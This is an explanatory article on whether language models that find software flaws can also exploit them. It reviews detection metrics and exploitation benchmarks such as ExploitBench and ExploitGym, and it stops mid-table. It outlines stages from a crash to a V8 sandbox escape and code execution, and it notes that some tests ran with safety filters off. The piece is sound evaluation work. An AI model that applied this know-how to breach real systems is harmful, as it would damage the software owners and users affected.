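# Do language models that detect software vulnerabilities also write working exploits?

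## The two skills and three meanings of "co-occur"

Security researchers use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to look for flaws in software and to write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Software makers want flaws found so that they can repair them, which is also why they pay human auditors. Exploit writing has a place in defence too, but it is much closer to what an attacker needs. It therefore matters in practice whether a model that is good at one is also good at the other. Existing answers seem to conflict, partly because "finding", "exploiting" and "going together" each have more than one meaning.

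### From a flaw to a breach

*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), presents a set of tests that includes a real flaw in a web application where customers keep projects. The server deletes a project at a user's request without checking who owns it, so any customer can delete any other customer's work.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break a security rule the software should enforce. Here the rule is that users may delete only their own projects. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes several definitions that cover weaknesses a person may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". The missing ownership check is an example of MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry covers systems that fail to stop one user from reaching another user's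 records, and it lists as a consequence that one user can view or modify another's information.

Getting from the code of this application to a lost project takes four steps.

| Step | Takes in | Gives out | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate | A codebase, or one piece of it | A suspect place in the code | The function that handles deletion |
| Explain | The suspect place and the code around it | The cause of the flaw and the rule it breaks | The function never compares the project's owner with the user who made the request |
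| Trigger | The explanation and a running copy of the software | An input that makes the flaw show itself | The server accepts one user's request to delete another user's project |
| Exploit | The trigger, and knowledge of any defences in the way | A demonstrated breach | The owner's project is gone from the database |

Locating can mean two tasks. In classification, the model receives a piece of code, say the deletion function alone, and judges whether it is vulnerable and of what type. In discovery, the model receives the whole codebase with no hint where to look, and must find the deletion function among perhaps thousands of sound ones. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) makes the same distinction when discussing existing tests: PrimeVul, a widely used dataset, labels single functions, and SecVulEval adds labels for single statements and some surrounding context,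 but neither requires an open-ended search through a real repository. A model may do well at classification and badly at discovery, because in classification the tester has already done the searching. "Detection" covers both tasks, so a detection score means little unless the reader knows which one was tested.

Triggering a flaw means producing an input that exposes it. Exploiting it means using it to carry out a demonstrated security breach, such as taking data, money or control. For the missing ownership check, these are almost the same step, because the request that reveals the missing check also destroys somebody's project. A model that can explain this flaw therefore has very little more to do to exploit it.

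Flaws in how a program handles memory are different, because the triggering input often only crashes the program, and a crash by itself gives an attacker no data or control. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) used known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They place several stages between the crash and full control, and argue that each demands different reasoning and different technical skill. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) give the model a triggering input at the start, so only the work after the trigger counts. They say this work depends on how the program arranges its memory while it runs and on getting past successive defences, so reading the source code is not enough.

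There is reason to expect the two skills to go together, because an exploit writer needs the explanation that a good finder produces. But they may diverge when an exploit requires a lot of work after the flaw is triggered. The result of a test should therefore depend on its mix of flaws. The same model could look equally good at both skills on a set of missing ownership checks, but better at finding flaws than exploiting them on a set of browser memory flaws.

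The four steps do not always come in order, either. Fuzzers, programs that run software on many automatically generated inputs, trigger flaws that nobody has yet explained. A model can also call a function vulnerable for the wrong reason and still be scored as correct.

The term "proof of concept" can refer to either of the last two steps, because it means an input or program that shows a flaw is real, whether it only triggers the flaw or fully exploits it. For the deletion flaw, a proof of concept is a finished attack, but for a browser flaw it is often a file that makes the browser crash. Lee and Brumley criticize existing tests of language models for counting a crash as successful exploitation. Their criticism applies to tests built on memory flaws but not to the deletion case, where the tester checks the database to see whether the project is gone.

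### Three questions about the same two scores

Even if a tester measures both skills properly, "co-occur" can mean three things. It can mean that models that score high on one skill also score high on the other, which matters to someone choosing among the models on sale today. It can mean that both skills rise from one model generation to the next, which matters to someone following the field. Or it can mean that a model can exploit the particular flaws it finds, which matters to someone running a single model on a single codebase. The figures below are invented, for two imaginary model families and one set of 100 flaws. The last column counts the flaws that the model both detects and exploits.

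| Model | Flaws found | Flaws exploited when the tester supplies them | Flaws both found and exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, older | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Birch, older | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Ash, newer | 50 | 30 | 5 |
| Birch, newer | 60 | 20 | 18 |

Detection and exploitation scores both rise from one generation to the next in the Ash and Birch families, so the two skills co-occur across generations. They do not co-occur among models of the same generation, where Birch finds more vulnerabilities and Ash exploits more.

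The two families differ in how often they exploit the flaws they find. The newer Ash exploits 5 of the 50 flaws it finds, a conversion rate of 10 percent. (The conversion rate is the share of found or supplied vulnerabilities for which a model produces a working exploit.) When the tester supplies all 100 flaws, it exploits 30, so most of its successes are on flaws it did not find. If finding and exploiting were unrelated, it would be expected to exploit about 15 of its 50 finds rather than 5. The newer Birch is the weaker exploiter overall, but it exploits 18 of its 60 finds, compared with the 12 expected if the two skills were unrelated. Real models could differ in this way if, for example, one like Ash were good at spotting memory flaws behind strong defences and one like Birch were good at spotting missing ownership checks, which are easy to exploit once seen.

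Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. Detection and exploitation scores both rise over time, but this is weak evidence of a link between them, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Average scores also can't show whether a model exploits the same bugs it detects. That requires a record of which flaws the model found and which it exploited.

### Rank correlation

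For the comparison across models, researchers often report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models on a scale from -1 to 1. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, -1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that a model's rank on one test gives little clue to its rank on the other.

The calculation throws away the scores and keeps the places. On finding, the four imaginary models line up as newer Birch, newer Ash, older Birch, older Ash. On exploitation the order is newer Ash, newer Birch, older Ash, older Birch. For each model one takes the difference between its two places, squares it, and adds up the squares. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* for each difference in place, the formula is:

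rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Every model here moves by one place, so the squares add up to 4, and rho is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6.

This moderate positive correlation comes entirely from putting old and new models in one list. Within each generation, the order on one test is the reverse of the order on the other. Any study that mixes weak and strong models can produce a correlation in this way. One remedy is partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores track each other among models of equal general ability.

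Four models is also a very small sample. Of the 24 possible orders, 5 give a rho of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would produce a rho that high about one time in five. And because rho ignores the size of the gaps between models, it cannot show that a model is equally good at the two skills. Rho could be a perfect 1 even if every model found more than half of the flaws and exploited fewer than one in twenty.

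### One score for two steps

Some tests run the whole chain at once. The model receives the software, and the tester counts only finished breaches. The result then obeys a simple identity:

chance of end-to-end success = chance of finding the bug × chance of exploiting it once found

Suppose one model finds 60 percent of flaws and exploits 10 percent of those it finds, while another finds 10 percent and exploits 60 percent of those. Each succeeds end to end with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. On 100 applications with one flaw each, either model would breach about six, so their end-to-end scores would be the same. However, the first model would give the applications' owners about 60 flaws to repair, and the second about 10. The second would also be far more dangerous when used by an attacker who already had a list of flaws, provided that its success rate held up on flaws it had not found itself.

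The second factor in the identity covers only flaws that the model has found, so a score on supplied flaws can't replace it. For the newer Ash, the identity gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which matches the 5 in the table. Using its 30 percent score on supplied flaws instead would give 0.15, three times the correct value.

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 70 deliberately vulnerable web systems. (An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions.) The agent first had to name the flaw. If it failed, the testers told it the answer and let it continue, so that a failure to find the flaw would not be counted as a failure to exploit it. One agent, Hexstrike-AI running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, named 38 of the 70 flaws (54.3 percent) and exploited 43 (61.4 percent). If the two successes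 were independent, an end-to-end test would have recorded about 33 percent, and that figure would not have shown that the agent exploited more flaws than it identified.

The agents in this study had to identify a known flaw in a running system by its public catalogue number, which is closer to recognition than to discovering a flaw in a codebase. The study's summary also makes the gap between finding and exploiting flaws look much larger than it is. It compares exploitation of up to 90 percent with finding of about 50 percent, but the 90 percent comes from runs on a subset of 50 flaws in which the agent could also consult a library of verified attack templates. With that library, the same agent also identified 90 percent of the flaws. Without it, the figures were 54 percent for finding and 66 percent for exploiting.

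### Why the answer matters

If a model can be good at finding vulnerabilities without being good at exploiting them, a company could offer one that helps people repair software but is of little direct use for breaking into it. In a test by Anthropic, its model Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to fit this description. Anthropic gave the model the vulnerabilities that the company had reported to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and asked for a working attack on each. Several hundred attempts produced two working attacks, and even those worked only with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic concluded that the model was "much better at finding these bugs than it is at exploiting them". InfoQ (2026) described the difference as a temporary advantage for defenders and relayed Anthropic's caution about the rate of progress.

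Each reading of "co-occur" bears on a different part of that hope. The comparison across models bears on whether anyone can choose a model that is good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. The trend across generations bears on how long such models would remain available. The bug-by-bug record bears on whether a person who points the model at a codebase gets only repairs or gets attacks as well. The time trend may be the least comforting of the three. Lee and Brumley gave models each flaw and its repair, so their test measured exploitation alone. They found that publicly available models routinely made V8 crash but almost never gained full control. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, gained full control on 18 of 41 flaws.

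A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them also has drawbacks for defenders. Wang and colleagues point out that working exploits help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide which repairs come first and check that a defence holds. With such a model, people have to do that work themselves. The model may also help attackers more than its low exploitation score suggests, because for a flaw like the missing ownership check, a clear explanation gives a human reader most of what the attack requires, and the reader can work out the rest.

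## How detection is scored, and what the scores miss

Tests of detection range from classifying a single function to finding vulnerabilities in a whole codebase, and they differ in how exact the model's answer must be. In most formats a weak model can score well without understanding the flaw, so a high score in those formats is poor evidence that the model knows what an exploit writer needs to know.

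### Yes or no on one function

In the simplest format, the model classifies one function as vulnerable or safe. The answer counts as right if it matches the label in the dataset. Researchers usually summarize the answers with three numbers. Recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that the model flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, so each false positive lowers it. F1 combines the two:

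F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test consists of 100 vulnerable functions and the repaired version of each. A model that answers "vulnerable" every time has a recall of 100 percent. Its precision is 50 percent, because half the functions it flags have been repaired, and its F1 is 0.67.

Flagging every function as vulnerable scores much lower when vulnerable code is rare, as it is in practice. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. On this dataset, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 0.06, while calling everything safe gives an accuracy of 97 percent. Both F1 and accuracy therefore mean little unless the reader knows what share of the code is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues propose measuring the share of vulnerable functions a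 model misses once the tester has tuned it to flag less than a fixed share of safe functions, such as 0.5 percent.

In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) used the yes/no format to choose a model for a programming tool. They ran 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases covering 11 types of flaw. GPT-5 came first with an F1 of 0.87, followed by o3-mini (which the paper's discussion calls o3) with 0.86. GPT-5 caught 98 percent of the flaws at a precision of 0.78, so more than one in five of its warnings was false. GPT-4o caught every flaw, but its precision was only 0.59. The four weakest of the ten models in the published table had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70, about what a model would get by flagging every case if half the cases are vulnerable.

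Johnson and colleagues then renamed the variables, methods and classes, which left every flaw in place. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.69 and GPT-5's from 0.87 to 0.84, while o3-mini's stayed the same. The best models do more than flag everything, at least on short test cases that have been public for years.

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, tested whether models detect vulnerabilities better when they also see the surrounding functions. They collected 509 flaws that involve more than one function from open-source projects in C, C++ and Python. Four low-cost models received the vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it. Given the function alone, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 98.5 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 97.6 percent and GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 75.6 percent.

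These figures measure only recall, because the test contained no safe functions. Precision was therefore always 1, and a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini was tested on some functions both with and without the code of the functions they call, and adding that code lowered its score from 74 to 54 percent. Without safe functions in the test, we can't tell whether the extra code made the model worse at recognizing flaws or just less likely to call any function vulnerable. The better evidence in this study is a manual check of the explanations for 251 functions. A single grader compared them with the public record of each flaw and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 full marks on 93.6 percent. A model couldn't get that result by labeling every function vulnerable, but it might by remembering the flaws, which were public and may have been in its training data.

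The labels are another source of error. Most large datasets start from commits (recorded changes to code) that repair a vulnerability, and label every function the commit changed as vulnerable. But programmers often change other things in the same commit. Ding and colleagues checked samples of 50 functions labelled vulnerable and reported their results alongside those of an earlier check. The labels were right for 24 percent of the functions checked in CodeXGLUE, 25 percent in BigVul and 60 percent in DiverseVul, all widely used datasets. The team reports 86 and 92 percent for PrimeVul's own two labelling methods. In some older datasets, copies of training functions also made up as much as 18.9 percent of the test portion.

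StarCoder2, an open model, had an F1 of 68.26 percent on BigVul and 3.09 percent on PrimeVul. Part of that drop may come from the datasets' different mixes of safe and vulnerable code. Still, flagging everything in the full PrimeVul dataset as vulnerable would score higher than 3 percent.

### A vulnerable function and its patched twin

Ding and colleagues also introduced a stricter test that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. The model judges them one at a time and gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that the patch identifies the code that matters, so a model that reasons about the code should change its answer when the patch is applied.

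The table shows how four hypothetical models do on this test with the same 100 pairs. A pair is reversed if the model labels the vulnerable function safe and the repaired one vulnerable.

| Model's habit | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each function | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 25 | 25 |
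| Often notices the repair | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 45 | 5 |

The model that often distinguishes repaired code from vulnerable code has the same F1 as the one that flags everything, but it gets 45 pairs right instead of none. Flagging by coin flip gets 25 pairs right by luck and reverses another 25. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) therefore subtracts reversed pairs from correct ones, so any model that flags at a fixed rate regardless of the code scores zero on average.

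In 2024, GPT-4 got 12.94 percent of PrimeVul's pairs right when prompted to reason step by step. Ding and colleagues concluded that it could not do better than random guessing.

Later models have not clearly improved on that figure. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that Claude Opus 4.8 got 9 percent right, GPT-5.2 got 8 percent, Grok 4.3 got 18 percent, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 17 percent. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models tested through an API, but it flagged both functions in 82 percent of pairs and got only 11 percent right. Across all combinations of these seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, and 0.16 with the share it got right.

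Other models tend to miss vulnerabilities. *TREAT* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged both functions as vulnerable in 72.4 percent of PrimeVul pairs, whereas Qwen2.5-72B judged both safe in 81.3 percent.

These scores alone don't show that the models can't detect the flaws, because wrong labels limit how high a model can score. If neither function in a pair is vulnerable, a perfect model would label both as not vulnerable and be marked wrong. Ding and colleagues found that only 36 percent of the labels in VulnPatchPairs, one of the six sets, were correct. PrimeVul's labels are much more accurate, so label errors cannot explain scores of 8 or 9 percent there.

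Missing context probably matters more. *SECODEPLT* (2024) points out that a function may take an argument defined elsewhere, and a model may then flag safe code because it cannot rule out a problem. Nobody has measured how well people do on the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk used, so we don't know what score would be a fair target.

The internal activity of the models also carries more information than their answers. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that activity. When the vulnerable and repaired versions of a function were almost equal in length, the probe ranked the vulnerable one higher 78 percent of the time for a typical model. A classifier that used only word frequencies did so 64 percent of the time. Cichoń and Dmitruk also ranked functions by the written verdicts of six models, which put the vulnerable version higher 50 to 57 percent of the time. But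 the probe performed close to chance when a patch had removed code instead of adding it, so it may be detecting added safety checks rather than the flaw itself.

The share of pairs a model reverses also indicates how good its judgment is. On the 1,000 pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 percent right and reversed 2 percent, so when its two answers differed, they were nearly always correct. The small model Qwen3-8B got 21 percent right but reversed 11 percent, so its judgment is weaker despite its higher pair score. The way the question is asked can also matter. A multi-agent system cited by Cichoń and Dmitruk, which first writes down how the code should behave, got 64 percent of PrimeVul's pairs right.

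### Naming the type or the line

Some testers ask for the type of flaw, the line that contains it or an explanation, to catch models that label code vulnerable for the wrong reason. A model can still earn some credit by guessing the most common type or marking many lines.

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, tested whether models could identify vulnerable functions and vulnerable lines in seven programming languages. GPT-4o, with extra training on the task and worked examples in the prompt, judged 72 percent of functions correctly. Its F1 on lines was 0.66, well above the roughly 0.25 that marking every line would give, since about one line in seven was vulnerable. However, the line test used only vulnerable functions, so the model didn't have to work out whether a function was vulnerable.

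A line is labeled vulnerable if the patch deleted it. When a patch only adds lines, there is nothing to label, so Shu and colleagues had to drop about 2,000 of some 10,000 vulnerable functions. A function with a missing ownership check is a typical example, because the usual patch is to add the check.

Asking models to explain a flaw separates strong models from weak ones better than asking only for a verdict. In the earlier results that Cichoń and Dmitruk review, large and small models score within a few points of each other on most tests of pairs. When a judge also assessed the explanation, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5 percent of pairs right and the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 7.5 percent. Models struggle to locate a flaw even when they have little code to search. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models the files that contained known flaws and asked for repairs. The best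 model repaired 5 of 23 flaws, and most failed attempts targeted the wrong place in the code.

### Auditing a whole repository

In the hardest format, the agent searches all the files in a project's repository for flaws. The tester compares the agent's report with a list of known flaws and calculates recall, the share of those flaws the agent found. A finding usually counts if it names the right place.

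Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, built such a test from 184 public security advisories. To score a hit, the agent must identify, to within five lines, both where an attacker's input enters and where the damage occurs. On the 31 hardest advisories, the best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the OpenHands scaffold, got 7 hits (22.6 percent). The same model got 3 hits in another scaffold, Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 did better in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Small differences mean little with so few cases, and the comparison included only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

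The task is also easier than real discovery in one respect, because the agent receives the advisory's title and description and has to locate the vulnerability they describe.

Recall alone rewards an agent for reporting too much. An agent that lists 500 suspicious places may hit more known flaws than one that lists five good ones, although a maintainer would much prefer the shorter list. A model may also give the right verdict from memory, without reading the code. *VulContextBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can tell if a commit introduces a flaw, notes that advisories and fixes appear in training data. VulnGym reduces this risk by using only advisories published from November 2025 onwards, after the models' training data ends. In *VulContextBench*, agents opened most of the relevant code but often left it out of the evidence they reported, so a low score may come from poor reporting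 as well as poor searching.

Nobody knows how many flaws a real codebase contains. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that this biases recall measured against a fixed list, because an agent gets no credit for finding a real flaw that isn't on the list. In one part of their test, they let five models explore 11 programs for 12 hours each and confirmed the bugs afterwards. Together the models found 13 distinct bugs, of which Qwen3.8-Max-Preview found seven and Qwen3.7-Max found none. Counting confirmed bugs excludes false positives and doesn't require a fixed list, but it doesn't show what share of all the bugs a model found, and some of the bugs may not affect security.

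### AISLE's test on isolated code

In April 2026 Anthropic publicized several old flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software. The security firm AISLE then tested small, cheap models, most of them open, on some of these flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models recognized a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time.

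Each model received only the vulnerable function, with a note on what the function did and which value came from the network, and made one attempt without tools. The same models' results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One model reproduced the full reasoning, and another labeled the code sound.

Within days, a reader tried the repaired FreeBSD function on one of the models, which still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions. AISLE had in effect switched from the yes/no format to the paired one, and most of the models' apparent success did not hold up.

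Critics also objected that the models were given isolated code. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to finding a needle in two pieces of straw rather than in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about the hints the models received. Fort concedes that the results are an upper bound on how the models would do in an unaided search. But he replies that a good scaffold narrows the search and so gives the model similar snippets, and that Anthropic's scaffold does this too.

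The reply is partly persuasive, but it assumes that the model can tell flawed snippets from safe ones once it has them. In a codebase of 10,000 functions with one flaw, a model that always recognizes the flaw but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the safe functions will produce about 50 false reports along with the true one. AISLE's false positive rate on the repaired function can't be applied to the whole codebase, because most safe functions look less like a flaw than a freshly repaired one does. The test gives no other estimate of how often the model would flag safe code, so recognizing the flaw in a supplied snippet is little evidence that the model would find it in a full codebase.

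AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells a security system that can run on different companies' models, and Fort argues that the system matters more than the model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits the firm with finding six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data. That record supports the claim about the system, but it doesn't show how much a small model would find without AISLE's scaffold and staff.

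### Which scores can stand beside an exploitation score

Exploitation tests on supplied flaws give the model the flaw's location and score whether it demonstrates a breach, which is very hard to do by guessing. The fairest detection test to compare them with also supplies the code, includes the repaired version, and requires the model to explain the flaw correctly. Neither kind of test then measures whether the model can search for the vulnerable code. A plain yes/no detection score is a poor comparison because a model's rank may depend mostly on how readily it flags code as vulnerable.

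Pair scores without explanations solve that problem but are too close together to rank models reliably. Cichoń and Dmitruk could confidently separate only 3 of 36 pairs of models with neighbouring ranks. A rank correlation between these scores and exploitation scores could therefore be near zero even if detection and exploitation skills were closely linked.

A repository audit, in which a model searches a whole codebase for flaws, is the right detection test to compare with an end-to-end attack. It is also the right test for measuring the share of detected flaws that the same model can exploit. The Detect tasks in EVMBench, which covers programs that run on blockchains, and in BountyBench are audits of this kind. The comparison is fair if the same agent works on the same flaws in the detection and exploitation tests, and if the tester reports false positives alongside recall.

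## How exploitation is scored, from a crash to full control

A model said to write exploits may only crash a program, gain some control over the program's memory, or run code of its choice on a system with all its normal defences. Many models can now cause a crash, but very few can run their own code on a fully defended system. Whether models that detect vulnerabilities also seem able to exploit them therefore depends partly on which of these results the tester counts as success.

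### Tests that accept a crash

*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a written description of a flaw and the affected codebase, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. An input that crashes both has probably hit some other bug. The AI Cyber Risk Benchmark, a 2024 test on the web server Nginx, also counts a crash as a pass.

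Producing a crash is harder than classifying code. The model has to work out how outside data reaches the flawed code and which values trigger the flaw. It also can't score by calling everything vulnerable, because the program has to crash. But a crash is still well short of a breach, and Lee and Brumley note that even a fuzzer can cause a crash.

*CyberGym* describes the flaw to the agent, so it doesn't test whether the agent can find one without a description. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) adds that test. In its 920 tasks, "end-to-end" means discovery, a proof of concept and a repair, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can carry out an attack.

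A crash isn't a reliable sign that a flaw is exploitable, either. Some flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, make its compiler produce wrong machine code. Lee and Brumley found that these flaws rarely cause a crash, so a test that relies on crashes will miss most of them. In ExploitGym, a test described below, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an input that crashed a debugging version of V8 but caused only an ordinary error in the release version. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into a working exploit, although only with several of V8's usual defences switched off.

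The best agents passed about 20 percent of *CyberGym*'s tasks when it came out in 2025. By June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent, Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. These scores are too high and too close to show much about which model is the better exploiter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics used such results against Anthropic, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The results of those two models differ much more on tests that continue past the crash.

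### ExploitBench's sixteen steps

Lee and Brumley, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, released ExploitBench in May 2026. It records how far a model gets with each of 41 known flaws in V8. The scale has 16 steps in five tiers:

- The two lowest steps require the model's input to reach the code that the patch changed.
- Three steps cover triggering the flaw, for example by causing a crash.
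- Four steps cover limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a flaw in V8 from affecting the rest of the program.
- Five steps cover learning where things lie in memory, and reading or changing memory, beyond that barrier.
- The top two steps require the model to redirect the program and then to run code of its own choosing.

A program, not a person or language model, grades the result. For the upper tiers, it sets a random challenge that an exploit can meet only if it has the ability being tested. It repeats the challenge three times, rearranging memory in between. A model therefore can't pass by claiming success or copying an address from a published write-up. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit.

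The model starts with a short description of the flaw and the patch that repairs it. It then has 300 turns, each a round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley ran every model three times on each flaw and counted a step as reached if any run reached it. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each of the upper four tiers. The last column is an exception and counts only the top step. The bottom two rows are calculated from these counts.

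| Model | Triggers the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Runs its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
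| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Models that succeed on 10 or more flaws* | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| *Rank correlation with triggering* | – | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

If a model needs to succeed on 10 flaws to count as able to exploit V8, seven of the nine models qualify when success means causing a crash, but only one qualifies when success means running its own code. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but a threshold of 5 gives similar results, with all nine models qualifying on crashes and one on running its own code.

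Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both reached the patched code on all 41 flaws, so they tie at the lowest tier. Mythos Preview then leads by 10 flaws for triggering and by 22 for gaining some control inside the sandbox. Its lead narrows to 19 and then 18 at higher tiers, because it also succeeds on fewer flaws there. The ratio between the two models keeps growing, however. Mythos Preview triggers 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5, gains some control inside the sandbox on 2.7 times as many, and gets past the sandbox on more than ten times as many.

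The sandbox is the hardest barrier for both models. Among the flaws where each model gained some control inside the sandbox, GPT-5.5 got past it on 2 of 13 and Mythos Preview on 21 of 35, or 60 percent. Lee and Brumley put Mythos Preview's rate at close to 100 percent, but they count only the 21 flaws on which it got past the sandbox, so their figure is true by definition.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of agents on long exploitation tasks, separately reports the share of runs that get beyond the sandbox, because several public models reach the sandbox and then struggle.

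### What the pass mark does to the correlation

Triggering the flaw is the closest measure in the table to detection, although the model has already seen from the patch where the flaw is. Across models, triggering has a rank correlation of 0.90 with gaining some control inside the sandbox and 0.55 with running code, with tied models given the average of their ranks. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that triggering is closely tied to the early stages of exploitation and only loosely tied to the last.

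The counts are consistent with a close link between detection and exploitation, since the model that triggers the most flaws is also the only one that runs its own code. The correlation is only 0.55, but that is the highest value possible when the other eight of the nine models tie at zero. A hard exploitation test can therefore produce a modest correlation even when the results are consistent with a close link. The low correlation here shows that the test was too hard to rank most of the models.

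An easy pass mark causes the opposite problem. If a crash counts as an exploit, much of the score reflects understanding the flaw, which a good detection test also measures. A high correlation between detection and exploitation scores would then be unsurprising, and would not show whether the same models can build an attack.

### Reading the leaderboard averages

The public ExploitBench leaderboard also gives each model's average number of steps out of 16. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 and reached the top tier on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached the top tier on two.

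*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 9.90 average comes from runs in which the test software automatically sent prompts, for instance when a model stopped early or was about to run out of turns. The Decoder mistakenly describes these prompts as occasional human hints. Without the prompts, the average was 9.55. They made no clear difference at the top of the scale either, where Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws without them and on 16 with them. The 21 comes from combining both sets of runs.

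GPT-5.5 had its two successes only in a proprietary scaffold. Lee and Brumley credit it with one success, in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. It had none with the plain setup used for every model in the table.

The average scores understate the gap between the two models in reaching the top tier. Reaching the code and triggering the flaw account for 5 of the 16 steps, so a model could average 5 by crashing V8 on every flaw and never getting further. GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, more than half of Mythos Preview's 9.90, but on the leaderboard it reached the top tier on fewer than a tenth as many flaws.

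The two companies with the leading scores, Anthropic and OpenAI, have a stake in them. Anthropic, which employs Cheng and colleagues, ran the Claude models itself and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results. OpenAI has since reported its own results and describes its later model GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. If that is right, the large gap in the table reflected the models available in May 2026 and closed quickly.

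### ExploitGym's 898 flaws

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software. Its 898 tasks are built on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the machine. Wang and colleagues, from a German Max Planck institute, Arizona State University and two University of California campuses, designed it with feedback and model access from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

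The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default it doesn't see the patch. It must run code with privileges it should not have, and prove this by retrieving a secret value from the target. An AI judge reads the record of the attempt to check that the agent used the flaw it was given.

At launch, each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the main defences and the providers' safety filters turned off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on.

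| Model | Secret retrieved through any flaw | Secret retrieved through the supplied flaw | The same, with defences on |
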